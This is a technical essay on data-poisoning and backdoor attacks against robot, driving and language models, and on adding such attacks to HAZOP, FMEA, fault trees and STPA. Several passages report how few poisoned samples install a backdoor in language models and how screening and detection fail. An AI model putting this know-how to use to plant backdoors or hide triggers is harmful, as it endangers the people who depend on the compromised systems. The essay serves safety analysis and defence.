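A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns from demonstrations, usually recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), triggers for such models can be words, pixels, physical objects or the robot's own state. *State Backdoor* (2026) tests robot-state triggers on five tasks with 10% of the data poisoned. Inspecting the scene would not reveal such a trigger.

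Huang and colleagues poisoned training demonstrations to make a robot ignore its instruction, pick up a trigger object and place it on a plate. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, simulated robots did this in 78.2% of runs, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. The better of two older attacks succeeded in 15.5% of runs.

An attacker who can only insert 1% of the data may succeed less often than three times out of four, because the attacker in this study also had full access to the model, optimised the trigger's texture, size and position, and controlled the training. In one setting where the full attack reached 86.4%, an unoptimised trigger reached 20.4%. An optimised trigger with a simpler training method reached 68.8%, so the choice of trigger seems to matter more than control of the training.

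The older attacks look weak only if the attacker needs the robot to complete the whole false task. One of them, GoBA, achieved this in about 13% of runs but made the robot fail its proper task in about 80%. Unpoisoned models failed the proper task about 13% of the time with the same trigger object in view. Failure of the proper task may be enough to create a hazard. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors while a robot is running, illustrates three outcomes: the robot moves away from its task, carries off the wrong object, or opens its gripper too early. The early release may be the most dangerous of these if the robot is carrying something hot or heavy.

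Huang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm trained on two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. When a blue cup was present, the arm placed it on the plate, as the attacker intended, in 46 of 80 trials and failed its proper task in 72. The 46 placements are stronger evidence that the poisoning worked than the 72 failures, because an unpoisoned arm would hardly ever complete the attacker's task by mistake. Even without the cup, the arm succeeded at its proper task in only 48 of 80 trials.

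Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tried a much simpler attack on an inexpensive arm that moves a Lego brick. They added a few poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, and in each the instruction contained a made-up word and the arm held a fixed position. These are the results of 90 runs per model with the word in the instruction:

| Poisoned episodes | Successful runs with the trigger word |
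|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (27.8%) |
| 1 | 6 (6.7%) |
| 3 | 0 |

Without the trigger word, all three models succeeded about half the time. Much of the drop from 50% to zero was not due to poisoning, because the strange word also reduced the unpoisoned model's success rate. But with three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into the attacker's chosen position, which an unfamiliar word alone is unlikely to cause. Whether a locked arm is a hazard depends on the robot's task, since it might be harmless on a workbench but dangerous while the robot is supporting a patient.

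### How an attacker reaches the data

The fraction of training data that is poisoned in an experiment is useful to an analyst only if they know whether a real attacker could supply that much data, which depends on where the data comes from.

Data scraped from the web is the most exposed to poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. Carmakers may start from a network that someone else trained on scraped data, even though they are unlikely to train sign classifiers on Wikipedia text themselves.

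Labelling contractors give attackers a narrower route. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate them but say researchers have studied this less. A labeller who can change only the labels can relabel signs or people that already have a distinctive feature, but can't add a yellow square to an image of a stop sign. Umbrellas and yellow helmets are therefore convenient triggers.

Fleet data comes from cars already on the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes attackers who intercept data during collection and insert, delete or alter records. An attacker without that access could put a yellow square on a real stop sign and wait for fleet cars to photograph it. But if honest labellers marked the pictures "stop sign", the classifier would learn to ignore the square, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. The danger is greater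 when the system learns from what drivers do, because an attacker who drives a fleet car supplies both the picture and the action the system learns to associate with it.

Open robotics datasets accept contributions from strangers. Bühler and Schutera report that the community collection for the LeRobot platform contained 22,900 episodes. An attacker would need to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes to reach 1% of that total, and could make them by editing existing recordings instead of operating a robot.

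A pretrained model can bring a backdoor with it even if all the carmaker's own data is clean, as the Swedish signs showed.

Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of uploading manipulated training images to a car's dataset as high, citing "easy injection". That rating seems right for an open collection but much too general for a private one. An analyst should identify how the images would enter the dataset before judging how easy the attack is, and record who could check the data along the way. Qi and colleagues, for example, suggest a detector based on data provenance, or records of where each item came from.

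### A number or a share?

Suppose a carmaker has 10 million labelled images. Poisoning 1% of them means changing 100,000. A dishonest labeller who handles 500 images a day would need 200 working days to do this, falsifying every label they handled. If a fixed 250 images were enough, the labeller would need only half a day. Collecting more clean images would make the 1% attack harder, but it would not stop the 250-image attack.

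For language models, the evidence suggests that a backdoor requires a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They inserted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

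The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor depends on the behaviour, so the figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make a language model misuse software tools. In 161 training runs, none of the backdoors took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. They became common from about 1,000. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the further training that commercial models receive.

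It is unclear how far this applies to physical systems. Bühler and Schutera always used 320 clean episodes, so the number and the share of poisoned episodes rose together, and they leave the question open for larger datasets. A physical trigger also varies more in appearance than a phrase does, so a network may need training images of a traffic cone from many angles and in different light, which could raise the number of poisoned images required. Experiments could test this by holding the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones.

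Until someone does this for driving data, an analyst should not put 250 in a worksheet as the number of images an attacker needs. The analyst also should not claim that a large dataset dilutes the poison, because the language-model results are good enough evidence to reject that claim unless the carmaker's own tests support it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a customer could ever be sure that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Their attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which lets them get whatever output they want by altering any input very slightly.

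One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and changes the output if they do. A customer who can only run the model will not find any input on which its output differs from the original model's, because that would require forging a signature. This works for any model if secure signature schemes exist. A customer who can read the model's parameters might still find the added component.

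The second result applies even to customers who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. The attacker uses clean data and follows the agreed training algorithm, but tampers with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It applies to two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

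Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of a detector that would work on every model, but they did not prove that someone can hide a backdoor this well in the deep networks that cars use. The tiny changes to an image that activate these backdoors would probably not survive printing, weather and a camera lens, so the result is more relevant to an attacker who can edit images inside the car.

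It also doesn't show that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think such attempts would probably fail, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if ordinary training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can learn the rule the same way. An attacker who can only supply labels therefore can't use cryptography to hide the rule.

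To reconstruct the trigger rule, a defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, and a carmaker is unlikely to have any before an incident. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule but not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned images themselves.

### What defenders can still do

Defenders can screen the training data for samples that look unusual to a network. *RPP* (2026) compares several screening methods. One caught 93.1% of the samples poisoned by a BadNets-style attack and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. Against a stealthier attack, it caught 12.1% and wrongly flagged 8.5%.

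In a dataset of 100,000 images with 250 poisoned, the first pair of rates would leave 17 poisoned images and discard about 5,600 clean ones. That would probably stop an attack that needs a few hundred images. The second pair would leave 220 poisoned images and discard about 8,500 clean ones, which is hardly better than deleting images at random. Detection can also get worse when classes are unbalanced, as they usually are in road data because some signs are much rarer than others. Another method detected every BadNets sample when the classes were balanced but only 67.3% when they were highly unbalanced, and its false alarms rose from 19.3% to 54.1%.

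Retraining on clean data weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors faded slowly with continued clean training. Huang and colleagues trained one of their backdoored robot models for 5,000 more steps on clean demonstrations, and the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the drop in attack success may be due to the robot performing worse in general.

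Other defences act on the input during operation. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how small the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. Noise should help little against a Post-it note or a cup, which are large, visible changes. The method in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) reconstructs suspicious parts of the image. In four grasping tasks with the trigger present, it restored the robot's average success rate to 74.17%. It suits triggers confined to one part of the image, so it would not obviously help against a trigger word.

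For outsourced training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with properly chosen random numbers. Such a proof requires a lot of computation and would not reveal poisoned data, because the supplier could run the algorithm correctly on a dataset that somebody else had corrupted.

A map of stop signs can protect the car even if nobody finds the backdoor, unless the carmaker built the map by running the same poisoned classifier on pictures of signs that already carried the trigger. The map would then be missing the same stop signs that the car fails to recognize.

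## Adding attacks to HAZOP, failure mode analysis and fault trees

Analysts can easily miss that a map was built with a poisoned classifier, because the two look like separate protections on a diagram. HAZOP, failure mode analysis and fault trees can all help find such weak points. To include attacks, analysts can add new prompts or ask whether someone could cause each existing entry on purpose.

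### Guide words for attackers

Winther, Johnsen and Gran (2001), in *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs*, added guide words and attributes for security so that a HAZOP team could handle attacks within its ordinary hazard analysis. Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004), in *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, found these new words too restrictive to bring out analysts' creativity, so they kept the standard guide words and reinterpreted them for security. They argue that guide words in general can prompt someone to think of a valve that opens halfway, when a checklist covers one that fails to open or close.

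HILLS, the hierarchical method that Qi and colleagues applied to the underwater vehicle looking for its dock, also adds prompts. The team holds a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. The system level includes the user, the hardware and data transmission. The machine-learning lifecycle level includes collecting, labelling and preprocessing data, choosing the training settings and deploying the model. The third level is inside the model. Each layer is a node if the model has five or fewer, and in larger models the team groups layers into blocks such as "feature extracting".

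A deviation at either of the two lower levels is a "latent hazard", because no hardware is involved there and it can't cause an accident directly. Low prediction accuracy is one example. A deliberate attack is a "threat". Qi and colleagues also introduce five guide words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, incapable and perturbed. They reserve "perturbed" for data that external attackers have altered, and record a "perturbed dataset" in the worksheet under the deviation "attacked". The published extract from the lifecycle level has three such entries:

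| Node | Threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection based on data provenance |
| Model deployment | Robustness attack (an adversarial input) | A calculated disturbance in the input | Defensive distillation |
| Model deployment | Backdoor | A disturbance in the input | Explaining the model's response to the input |

The backdoor entry covers only the trigger, not the poisoning that put the backdoor into the model. A team using this entry would examine inputs and might never ask who supplied the training images. A second entry under data collection would fix that. The causes are also too vague to act on, since "contaminated input data" more or less defines poisoning without identifying who could contaminate the data or how.

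The guide word "perturbed" implies a cause, so the team must decide that an outsider is responsible before it has looked for causes. "No", "less" and "other than" describe only how a value differs from the intended one. A bribed labeller is arguably not an external attacker, and the published labelling entries attribute bad labels only to mistakes and incomplete data. It seems better to find the deviation with the ordinary guide words, list accidental and deliberate causes together, and keep "perturbed" as a last check at each node.

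The analysis must also connect the levels, because a poisoned dataset matters only if it can make the vehicle do something dangerous. Qi and colleagues suggest matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level may be related to "no action" at another. They acknowledge that this works only when the experts choose identical words, and sketch a probability network as an alternative. The published system-level extract has no attack entries, so matching words would not connect data poisoning to the vehicle's erratic trajectory.

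Qi and colleagues demonstrated HILLS on one vehicle, but their study did not show that it finds more than ordinary HAZOP. They did not have another team analyse the vehicle with ordinary HAZOP, count what each team found, or test the mitigations in the worksheet. When they later applied the same idea to STPA, they did compare the extended method with the ordinary one. The HILLS case study is good evidence that a team can fill in such a worksheet for a real design, but it doesn't establish how many attacks the team would miss.

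### Two rows for the stop sign

For the car at the stop sign, the two rows below use the standard guide word "other than" and give each kind of cause its own column:

| Node and deviation | Result | Accidental causes | Deliberate causes | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from classifier to planner: a label other than "stop sign" | Hazard: the car enters the junction without stopping | Rare sign design; glare | Sticker on the sign; backdoor trigger on the sign | A map of stop signs from an independent source |
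| Labelling of training images: a label other than the true one | Latent hazard: the classifier learns a false association | Tired or untrained labeller | Bribed labeller; outsider who uploads mislabelled images | Relabelling of a random sample by another firm |

The result in the second row is a cause in the first, so the analyst can trace a path from the labelling office to the junction. The mitigation has to suit both columns. Having a colleague at the same desk check the labels would catch many honest mistakes, but someone who bribed the labeller might also bribe the colleague.

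### A mitigation that no longer stands

Defensive distillation was already discredited when Qi and colleagues listed it in HILLS as the mitigation for adversarial inputs. The method, proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), trains a classifier on another network's output probabilities instead of plain labels. In that paper, it cut the success rate for creating adversarial inputs from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network.

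The attacks failed because they searched by following the classifier's gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of 10³⁰. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the classifier's last step, the softmax, which turns a score for each label into a probability. Distillation makes the scores very large. If the best score exceeds the next by 5, for example, the second label's probability is about e⁻⁵ of the first's, or 0.7%. If the gap is 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The search then has no gradient to follow, though the inputs that fool the classifier still exist.

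Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a second paper that year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could now evade the defence and proposed a variant. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still reported the weakness a few months before HILLS appeared.

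An analyst should therefore remove the original method from the worksheet. These experiments used small images rather than pictures of an underwater dock, but anyone who relies on a defence has to show that it works, and the main evidence for this one no longer holds. A mitigation entry would be more useful if it recorded the attack used to test the defence, the date, and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

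### Failure modes with an attacker behind them

Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, extended FMEA into failure mode, vulnerability and effects analysis (FMVEA). They kept the chain from cause to effect and found a security counterpart for each link. The last column applies their scheme to the car:

| FMEA | FMVEA, for an attack | Poisoned stop-sign images |
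|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability, and a threat agent who exploits it | Nobody checks the labels; a bribed labeller |
| Failure mode | Threat mode | Tampering with data |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | The classifier reports stop signs as speed limits |
| Frequency | Attack probability score | The labeller's motivation and capability, plus the system's exposure |

The threat modes come from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of attack on software: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), disclosing information, denying service and gaining privileges. For each component, the analyst asks what each kind of attack would mean.

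Schmittner and colleagues analysed an engine test stand. In the worst case they found, an attacker with access to the stand's internal wiring poses as a measuring device, intercepts a change of settings and confirms it without applying it. The instruments then run with conflicting settings, which could destroy the engine and the stand. In a much milder case, an attacker sets up a fake mobile-phone base station and steals login details from the stand's remote connection.

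The probability score adds four ratings from 1 to 3: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how reachable the system is and how standard its parts are. An insider gets 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities, and the internal wiring gets 2 for reachability and 2 for standard parts, a total of 8. The mobile connection gets 3 and 2, so the same insider scores 9 there. It is odd that an insider with low technical skill and direct access to the wiring should find it easier to run a fake base station. The sum rates the attacker and the system separately, so it can't reflect a particular attacker's better access to some routes than others. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated against failure probabilities, and they call the scheme a first approach.

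FMVEA handles poisoned training images better than stickers on road signs. Its threat mode "tampering with data" describes a changed label exactly, but a sticker changes the sign itself, which the camera then records accurately. The reachability rating fits stickers even less well, because it gives the lowest score to a system without a network connection. Anyone who can reach a sign on such a car's route may still be able to attack it. For a sensor, the analyst should base the rating on who can get into its field of view, and add "altered scene" to the six threat modes.

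FMEA also examines single causes, and Schmittner and colleagues warn that it could therefore miss multi-stage attacks. A backdoor is one such attack, since it needs both poisoned data and a trigger. One remedy is to combine methods. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) mentions a railway study in which analysts used attack trees to work out the scenarios and FMVEA to assess their effects. The "AI-FMEA" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) at least puts attacks and accidents in the same worksheet, listing adversarial conditions as causes alongside data, models, tools, operating environments and organisational failings.

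Schmittner and colleagues add that security measures stay effective for a much shorter time than safety measures and need more frequent updates. Defensive distillation, for example, stayed effective for less than a year.

### Joining an attack tree to a fault tree

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the attacker's steps at the bottom, joined by AND and OR gates as in a fault tree. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that the basic forms of the two are mathematically equivalent. Both yield minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

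Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently at an OR gate, however. In a fault tree, the analyst computes the probability that at least one event happens. In an attack tree, the analyst usually takes the highest single probability, because an attacker may try only the most promising option. For one small tree in the paper, the first rule gives 0.455 and the second gives 0.35.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer (2013), in *Combination of Safety and Security Analysis*, describe how to join the trees. The analyst starts with a finished fault tree and asks of each basic event whether someone could also cause it deliberately. If so, an OR gate takes the event's place, with the accident on one side and the attack on the other. For the car with a map, the result is:

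```
The planner has no reason to stop (AND)
├── The classifier misses the sign (OR)
│   ├── a: accidental error
│   └── x: someone puts a sticker on the sign
└── The map lacks the sign (OR)
    ├── b: accidental omission
    └── y: someone deletes the map entry
```

The tree has four minimal cut sets. With the earlier illustrative figures of 1 in 1,000 for a and 1 in 100 for b:

| Cut set | Meaning | Rating |
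|---|---|---|
| a, b | Two accidents | 1 in 100,000 approaches, if independent |
| x, b | A sticker where the map has a gap | 1 in 100, if the attacker picks a junction at random |
| a, y | An accidental error where someone deleted the entry | 1 in 1,000 approaches to that junction |
| x, y | Two attacks | No probability; rate the pair together |

Steiner and Liggesmeyer consider mixed cut sets such as {x, b} easier to manage than sets containing only attacks, because the probability of the accidental event is an upper limit on the probability of the whole set. They recommend adding protections whose failure would be accidental, so that no cut set consists only of attacks. This is good advice, but the limit holds only if the attacker can't tell where or when the accidental event has happened. An attacker who can look at the car's map can choose a junction that is missing from it, which raises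 the probability of the accidental event from 1 in 100 to 1.

### One attacker on both sides of an AND gate

*Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, also by Steiner and Liggesmeyer, explains that multiplying probabilities at an AND gate doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker who needs two steps and succeeds at the first will almost certainly try the second. The paper therefore rates the set of steps as a whole as low, medium or high. An AND gate takes the lowest rating among its inputs and an OR gate takes the highest.

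Taking the lowest rating is cautious, since two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. It also ignores the number of steps, so an attack with ten "medium" steps gets the same rating as an attack with one.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer's 2013 cruise-control example shows how much the rule matters. A car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead using its own distance sensor and a radio message from that vehicle. An accidental sensor error has a probability of 0.001 and a false distance in the message has a probability of 0.017, so the probability of both occurring together is 0.000017. They rate an attack that jams the sensor and tampers with the message "high", the same as tampering with the message alone. The second source of information therefore makes the accident much less likely but doesn't lower the attack's rating.

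In a later example, an infusion pump, accidental failures that lead to a wrong dose without an alarm have a combined probability of about 1 in 10 million. The attack requires plugging into the pump's network port and logging in through a service that requires no password, and both steps are rated "high". The analyst reports the two results side by side, as (10⁻⁷, high), because there is no sound way to merge them. The probability alone would leave out the attack and make the pump seem safe.

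Sometimes a single action sets off both branches, such as putting a backdoor trigger on a sign before the poisoned classifier maps it. Call this event z. It belongs under both OR gates, and the tree becomes

(a ∨ x ∨ z) ∧ (b ∨ y ∨ z) = z ∨ [(a ∨ x) ∧ (b ∨ y)],

where ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. Now z is a cut set by itself, and the map offers no protection against it. The analyst has to draw z as one event with two parents, as Budde and colleagues do in one of their diagrams. If it appears as two separate events, the usual calculation goes badly wrong. If one sign in 10,000 were affected, multiplying the branches would give 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000. An object like the one in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) has the same place in a tree with two sensors.

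Shared access can undermine an AND gate too. Jamieson et al. (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, describe a generator whose control system connects it to the grid only when the two are synchronised. If that fails, a relay detects the surge of current and disconnects the generator before damage occurs. Both devices take their settings from one engineering workstation. An attacker who gets into the workstation can raise the relay's threshold and then connect the generator out of step. In a 2007 test, repeated connections of this kind destroyed a 28-tonne generator within a minute. Jamieson et al. call this a hazardous vulnerability, in which the attacker both creates the need for the protection and disables it.

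For every AND gate, the analyst should look for anything the branches share, such as a workstation, a supplier, a password or a training set. Two branches that use different sensors can still depend on images labelled by the same firm.

*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) combines attack trees with fault trees and computes the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption. Budde and colleagues noted in 2021 that none of the combined trees they knew of included defences. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) and *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) add countermeasures to the tree. This helps an analyst see which cut sets a countermeasure would block if it works, but a weak countermeasure, such as defensive distillation, would look as reliable in the tree as any other.

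### When no component deviates

Guide words help a team find wrong or missing data passed between parts of a system. For example, the team can write down the deviation "a label other than 'stop sign'" before anyone has thought of its possible causes, which include a sticker on the sign, a backdoor in the model and a forgotten sign design. The weakness of guide words is that HAZOP is built on the assumption that harm requires a deviation from the design intent.

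An attacker could put up a real stop sign beside a fast road. The camera would capture it clearly, the classifier would identify it correctly, and the planner would brake as designed, but a lorry could then hit the car from behind. A HAZOP team that applies the guide words "no", "less" and "other than" to the car's components would find nothing wrong with any of them. The team might find the attack if it treated the road as a node and applied "as well as" to its signs, but teams usually choose their nodes from the system they are building.

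FMEA has the same limitation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that FMEA leaves the behaviour of the whole system out of scope and should be used within a wider framework that covers it. A fault tree can include the stolen sign, because the analyst starts from the collision, but only if someone thinks of it. The danger in this scenario comes from a braking command that would be right at a junction but is wrong in fast traffic, and nothing in the car needs repair.

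## Adding attacks to STPA

STPA makes the case of a real stop sign beside a fast road easier to find, because the analyst asks when each of the car's commands would be dangerous. STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, has the same four steps. The analyst considers attackers only in the fourth step, when looking for the causes of an unsafe command.

### The four steps at the stop sign

In the first step, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the car, loss L-1 is death or injury and L-2 is damage to vehicles. It has at least two hazards, and the brackets show which losses each could cause:

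- H-1: the car enters a junction without stopping at the stop sign [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: the car brakes when a vehicle behind is too close to avoid it [L-1, L-2]

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must stop at every stop sign". Another constraint is that if the car fails to stop, it must detect and avoid crossing traffic.

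The second step is to draw the control structure. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the basic loop. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback, which it uses to update its process model, a record of the state the process is in. A control algorithm then chooses the next command from that record. For the car, a simple version looks like this:

```
Carmaker
   ↓ software and map updates      ↑ recorded images
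Planner (process model: is there a stop sign, how far away, how fast is the car?)
   ↓ brake command                 ↑ sign report from the classifier, speed
Car on the road
```

The planner chooses commands from its process model, so anything that makes the model wrong can lead to a wrong command.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks in which contexts it would lead to a hazard. These are the results for the brake command:

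| Type | Unsafe command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner doesn't command braking when a stop sign is within stopping distance | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | The planner commands braking in fast traffic with a vehicle close behind | H-2 |
| Wrong time | The planner commands braking too late for even an emergency stop | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The planner releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the line | H-1 |

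*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI systems, explains that the analyst doesn't yet look for causes or ask whether the design already prevents the unsafe command. The table is therefore the same whether the analyst is worried about accidents or attacks. The stop sign beside the fast road belongs in the second row.

The fourth step, constructing scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur, is the least mechanical. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

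### One unsafe command, two kinds of scenario

Take the command in the first row, no braking when a stop sign is within stopping distance. Ordinary STPA would produce the middle column below, and STPA-Sec adds the last one:

| What goes wrong in the loop | Accidental scenario | Deliberate scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The sign report is wrong | The training images lacked this sign design | Someone puts a sticker or a backdoor trigger on the sign |
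| The sign report is late | Other tasks overload the car's computer | Someone displays an image that makes the network run slowly |
| The process model is wrong despite a correct report | The planner discards the report because an old map shows no stop sign | Someone deletes the sign from the map |
| The control algorithm is wrong | Engineers made the planner wait for too many detections | Someone sends the car an altered planner in a software update |

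The car might also fail to carry out a correct command from the planner, because the brakes are worn or an attacker blocks the message to them. Leveson and Thomas treat such cases as a separate group of scenarios, since the command was safe.

Putting attackers last was deliberate. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) shifted the focus of security analysis from threats to the system structure that lets a threat cause a loss. The carmaker controls that structure, but it has little control over who might attack and can't list every possible attacker. Changing the design may also stop attacks that nobody on the team thought of.

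The second row of the table shows how this can work. Suppose the engineers add a constraint that the planner must start slowing the car if it receives no report for 0.3 seconds, in which time the car travels about 4 metres. The planner then responds in the same way to an overloaded computer and a deliberately slowed network, without having to identify the cause.

But an attacker who can delay the reports at will can now use the same constraint to make the car slow down on a fast road, which is H-2. An overloaded computer would do this only occasionally, whereas an attacker can choose a moment when a lorry is close behind. The analyst should therefore return to the third step with every new constraint and treat the braking it causes as another command that could be unsafe.

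*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) combines the safety and security versions of STPA in one process for the automatic emergency braking of a highly automated car. It also uses the method to look for gaps in existing designs.

### Drawing the training process as control loops

The deliberate scenarios above include a backdoor trigger on the sign but not the poisoned images that made the trigger work. The control structure omits those images because it shows the car in operation and leaves out the people who collected the data and trained the classifier.

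DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds the stages of development to the diagram: preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment. Each stage has developers who take actions and receive feedback, so the analyst can examine their decisions in the same way as the planner's commands. DeepSTPA also shows the trained model's layers as separate functions.

DeepSTPA keeps STPA's four types of unsafe command but divides "given when harmful" into four subtypes: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. These subtypes match guide words from HILLS, which is based on HAZOP.

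Qi and colleagues demonstrated the method on automatic emergency braking, starting from a published STPA of such a system. Their braking controller was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the highest. The network trains in a simulator, so the data-preparation stage became "environment preparation", in which a developer writes the reward function and designs the simulated scenarios.

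They gave five examples of unsafe actions:

| Where | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Environment preparation | The developer designs an incomplete reward function |
| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Operation | The braking component doesn't give the correct signal |
| Inside the model | A layer's filter is too large or moves in steps that are too big, so it extracts too little information |
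| Inside the model | The estimated reward of an action differs from the true maximum |

Ordinary STPA would find only the third. With the larger diagram, an analyst can trace that wrong signal back through deployment, evaluation and training to the reward function. For the last example, Qi and colleagues also worked out possible causes, such as a model that generalises poorly or a simulator that gives rewards too rarely. They then derived requirements, including more varied training data and more frequent rewards.

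The last two examples are commands only in a loose sense. An oversized filter is a design fault, and a wrong estimate is an error in a calculation. Neither is an instruction that somebody could have withheld or given later, so the four types of unsafe command don't help much in finding them. The development loops seem more useful, because a person decides whether to accept a dataset or release a model.

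In a comparison table, Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA "partially". They rated DeepSTPA high in time, cost and difficulty, and STPA low. These are their own ratings of their own method on one system, not counts from independent teams. They also note that a diagram with more control actions will naturally yield more unsafe control actions. The result supports using the larger diagram for trained components, but it doesn't show how many important hazards ordinary STPA would miss.

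None of the five braking examples involves an attacker. "Perturbed" is available as a subtype, but the case study doesn't work through a poisoned dataset. Adding one to the stop-sign example is fairly simple. Suppose a data manager at the carmaker decides whether to accept each batch of labelled images. The unsafe action is "the data manager accepts a batch when it contains false stop-sign labels", and the feedback is an audit of some of the labels.

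Say a batch contains 10,000 images, a bribed labeller has falsified 20 of them, and the audit checks 500 images chosen at random. Each false label has a 95% chance of escaping the audit, so all 20 escape with a probability of about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The data manager would then accept the batch after a perfect audit. If the labeller knows which 500 images the firm will check, the probability of this rises to nearly 1. (The numbers are illustrative.) Honest mistakes can escape the same audit, but a tired labeller doesn't deliberately keep them out of the sample. The analyst could therefore add the constraint that labellers must not know which images the auditors will choose.

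The release decision also needs to be drawn as a control loop. A manager releases the classifier after a test on clean images, which can't reveal a backdoor. In STPA terms, the manager's process model includes the belief that the classifier is sound, and the loop lacks the feedback that could correct that belief. Analysts can find this gap by drawing the loop, even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like.

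### False readings in medical devices

Many medical devices with trained components have a control structure that the manufacturer doesn't fully decide. A patient may connect an insulin-dosing app to a glucose meter, a phone and a home router from three other companies. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for finding attacks that enter through such equipment. In earlier work, members of the group examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They based this on known weaknesses and did not test attacks on the devices.

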